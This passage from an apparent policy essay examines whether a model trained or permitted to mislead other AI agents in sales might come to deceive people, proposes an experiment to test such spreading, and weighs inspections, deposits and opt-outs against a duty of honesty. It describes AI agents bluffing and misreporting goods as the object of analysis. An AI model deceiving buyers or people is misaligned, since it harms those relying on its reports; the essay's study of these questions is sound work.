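When a developer permits a model to mislead other agents, how broadly the model applies that permission may depend on the reason the developer gives. If the reason is that bluffing about other bidders is part of this game, the model might bluff only there. But "honesty is owed only to things with minds" is a general principle, and the model could use it to justify deceiving a person whose mind it had some reason to discount.

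It is also possible that training would change a model's behaviour only in situations like those it was trained on. A permission to lie to machines would then not spread to other situations. But the ban on lying to people has to hold in new situations, and with such training the developer could not count on the model to apply the distinction between machines and people correctly in an unfamiliar sale.

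Lying might also spread from one agent to another. A buying agent that discovers a lie might lie in turn when it next sells something, or it might only become more suspicious.

People's attitudes to deception may change as well. Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023), in *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, cite work by Mell and colleagues in which people were more willing to endorse an AI deceiving on their behalf after a tough negotiation with an agent. A householder whose agent keeps losing to agents that lie may well ask for one that lies too. Sarkadi and colleagues also describe a simulation in which malicious deception emerged in a society of humans and AI agents and destabilised cooperation, until a decentralised system of regulation restored it. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with people, because a simulation only shows what can follow from its assumptions.

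A model trained to mislead other agents could plausibly come to mislead people too, but this is unproven. People can bluff at poker without lying to their doctors, and a model might also keep its contexts separate. A fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could train one copy of a model to misreport goods to buyers labelled as AI agents, train another to sell to the same buyers honestly, and then have both sell to buyers labelled as people. A third copy, trained to misreport but given an explicit rule against lying to people, would show whether the rule keeps the dishonesty from spreading. The argument about reports that people later read does not depend on the result.

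### Checking instead of trusting

The opposing view is that an open market where strangers run the agents should not depend on honesty. Anyone can run a selling agent from anywhere, under any name, on a model whose developer has no honesty rule. A duty of honesty would bind the sellers who were already inclined to obey it, and the rest would keep the money they made by lying. In the version of the pump market where one in five lied, that was $82,800 per 100 pumps. On this view, buyers should assume that every report is worthless and pay only for what they can verify.

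The numbers show when this works. Suppose an inspection reveals a pump's true condition and every seller reports "sound". The buying agents inspect all 100 pumps and buy the 40 sound ones, so at a cost of *c* per inspection the firms gain

$120,000 − 100*c*.

The firms gain as long as an inspection costs less than $1,200. At $300 per inspection, they gain $90,000, and the market stays open even though every seller of a defective pump lies.

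Inspection can pay even when most sellers are honest. If one in five sellers of defective pumps lies, the agents need to inspect only the 52 pumps reported as sound. This costs $15,600 and leaves the firms with a gain of $104,400, compared with $84,000 if the agents trusted the reports. If every seller were honest, the firms could skip the inspections and gain the full $120,000.

Buyers can check some goods very cheaply. A buyer of software tools could try each one on a few questions before choosing, as Tang and colleagues did with their 20 tools before opening the market. Other purchases are harder to check. Agents already make payments worth fractions of a cent, less than almost any inspection would cost. A seller of data may be unable to let a buyer inspect it without giving it away. A buying agent also cannot inspect a rival bid that exists only in another seller's message.

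The larger problem is that a buying agent usually reads an inspector's certificate instead of observing the pump, so Ward and colleagues' theorem does not protect it. If people are allowed to lie to machines, the inspector is allowed to lie to the buying agent too, perhaps for a share of the seller's $7,000. Verification therefore still needs someone with a duty to tell software the truth, unless the agent can run the check itself.

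Identity checks have a similar limit, because a seller with a verified name can still misdescribe a pump. But they would make it harder for a seller to shed a bad reputation by opening a new account, and harder to pass off a planted instruction as the firm's order. The CMA expects reliable ways of verifying an agent's identity and authority to become essential.

Deposits are a more promising substitute. In the market run by Lei and colleagues, sellers misdescribed far fewer goods when they could stake money on their claims. In the pump market, a seller with no reputation to protect clears $6,900 by lying. If a false report costs the seller its deposit half the time, the deposit must be more than

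$6,900 / 0.5 = $13,800

to make lying unprofitable. That is nearly twice the price of the pump, which honest sellers may struggle to put up. Somebody must also decide what "sound" meant and whether the report was false. A deposit is really a way of enforcing a duty of honesty, and a market that uses one has not done without the duty.

The case for letting markets opt out of part of it is stronger. Klass names three considerations for deciding when the law should recognise consent to being deceived: the purpose of the law in question, the type of deceptive act, and whether there is a reliable test for when the parties have agreed. Agents could provide such a test, because two firms' software could record in a signed message which kinds of statement neither side may rely on. A bluff about a rival bid is a good candidate for an opt-out, since it mainly moves money between two parties who both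 accepted the risk. False reports about the condition of goods are a poor candidate because they also harm other sellers. When buyers can no longer rely on such reports, the owners of the 40 sound pumps lose their sales, even though they were not party to any agreement between a liar and its buyer.
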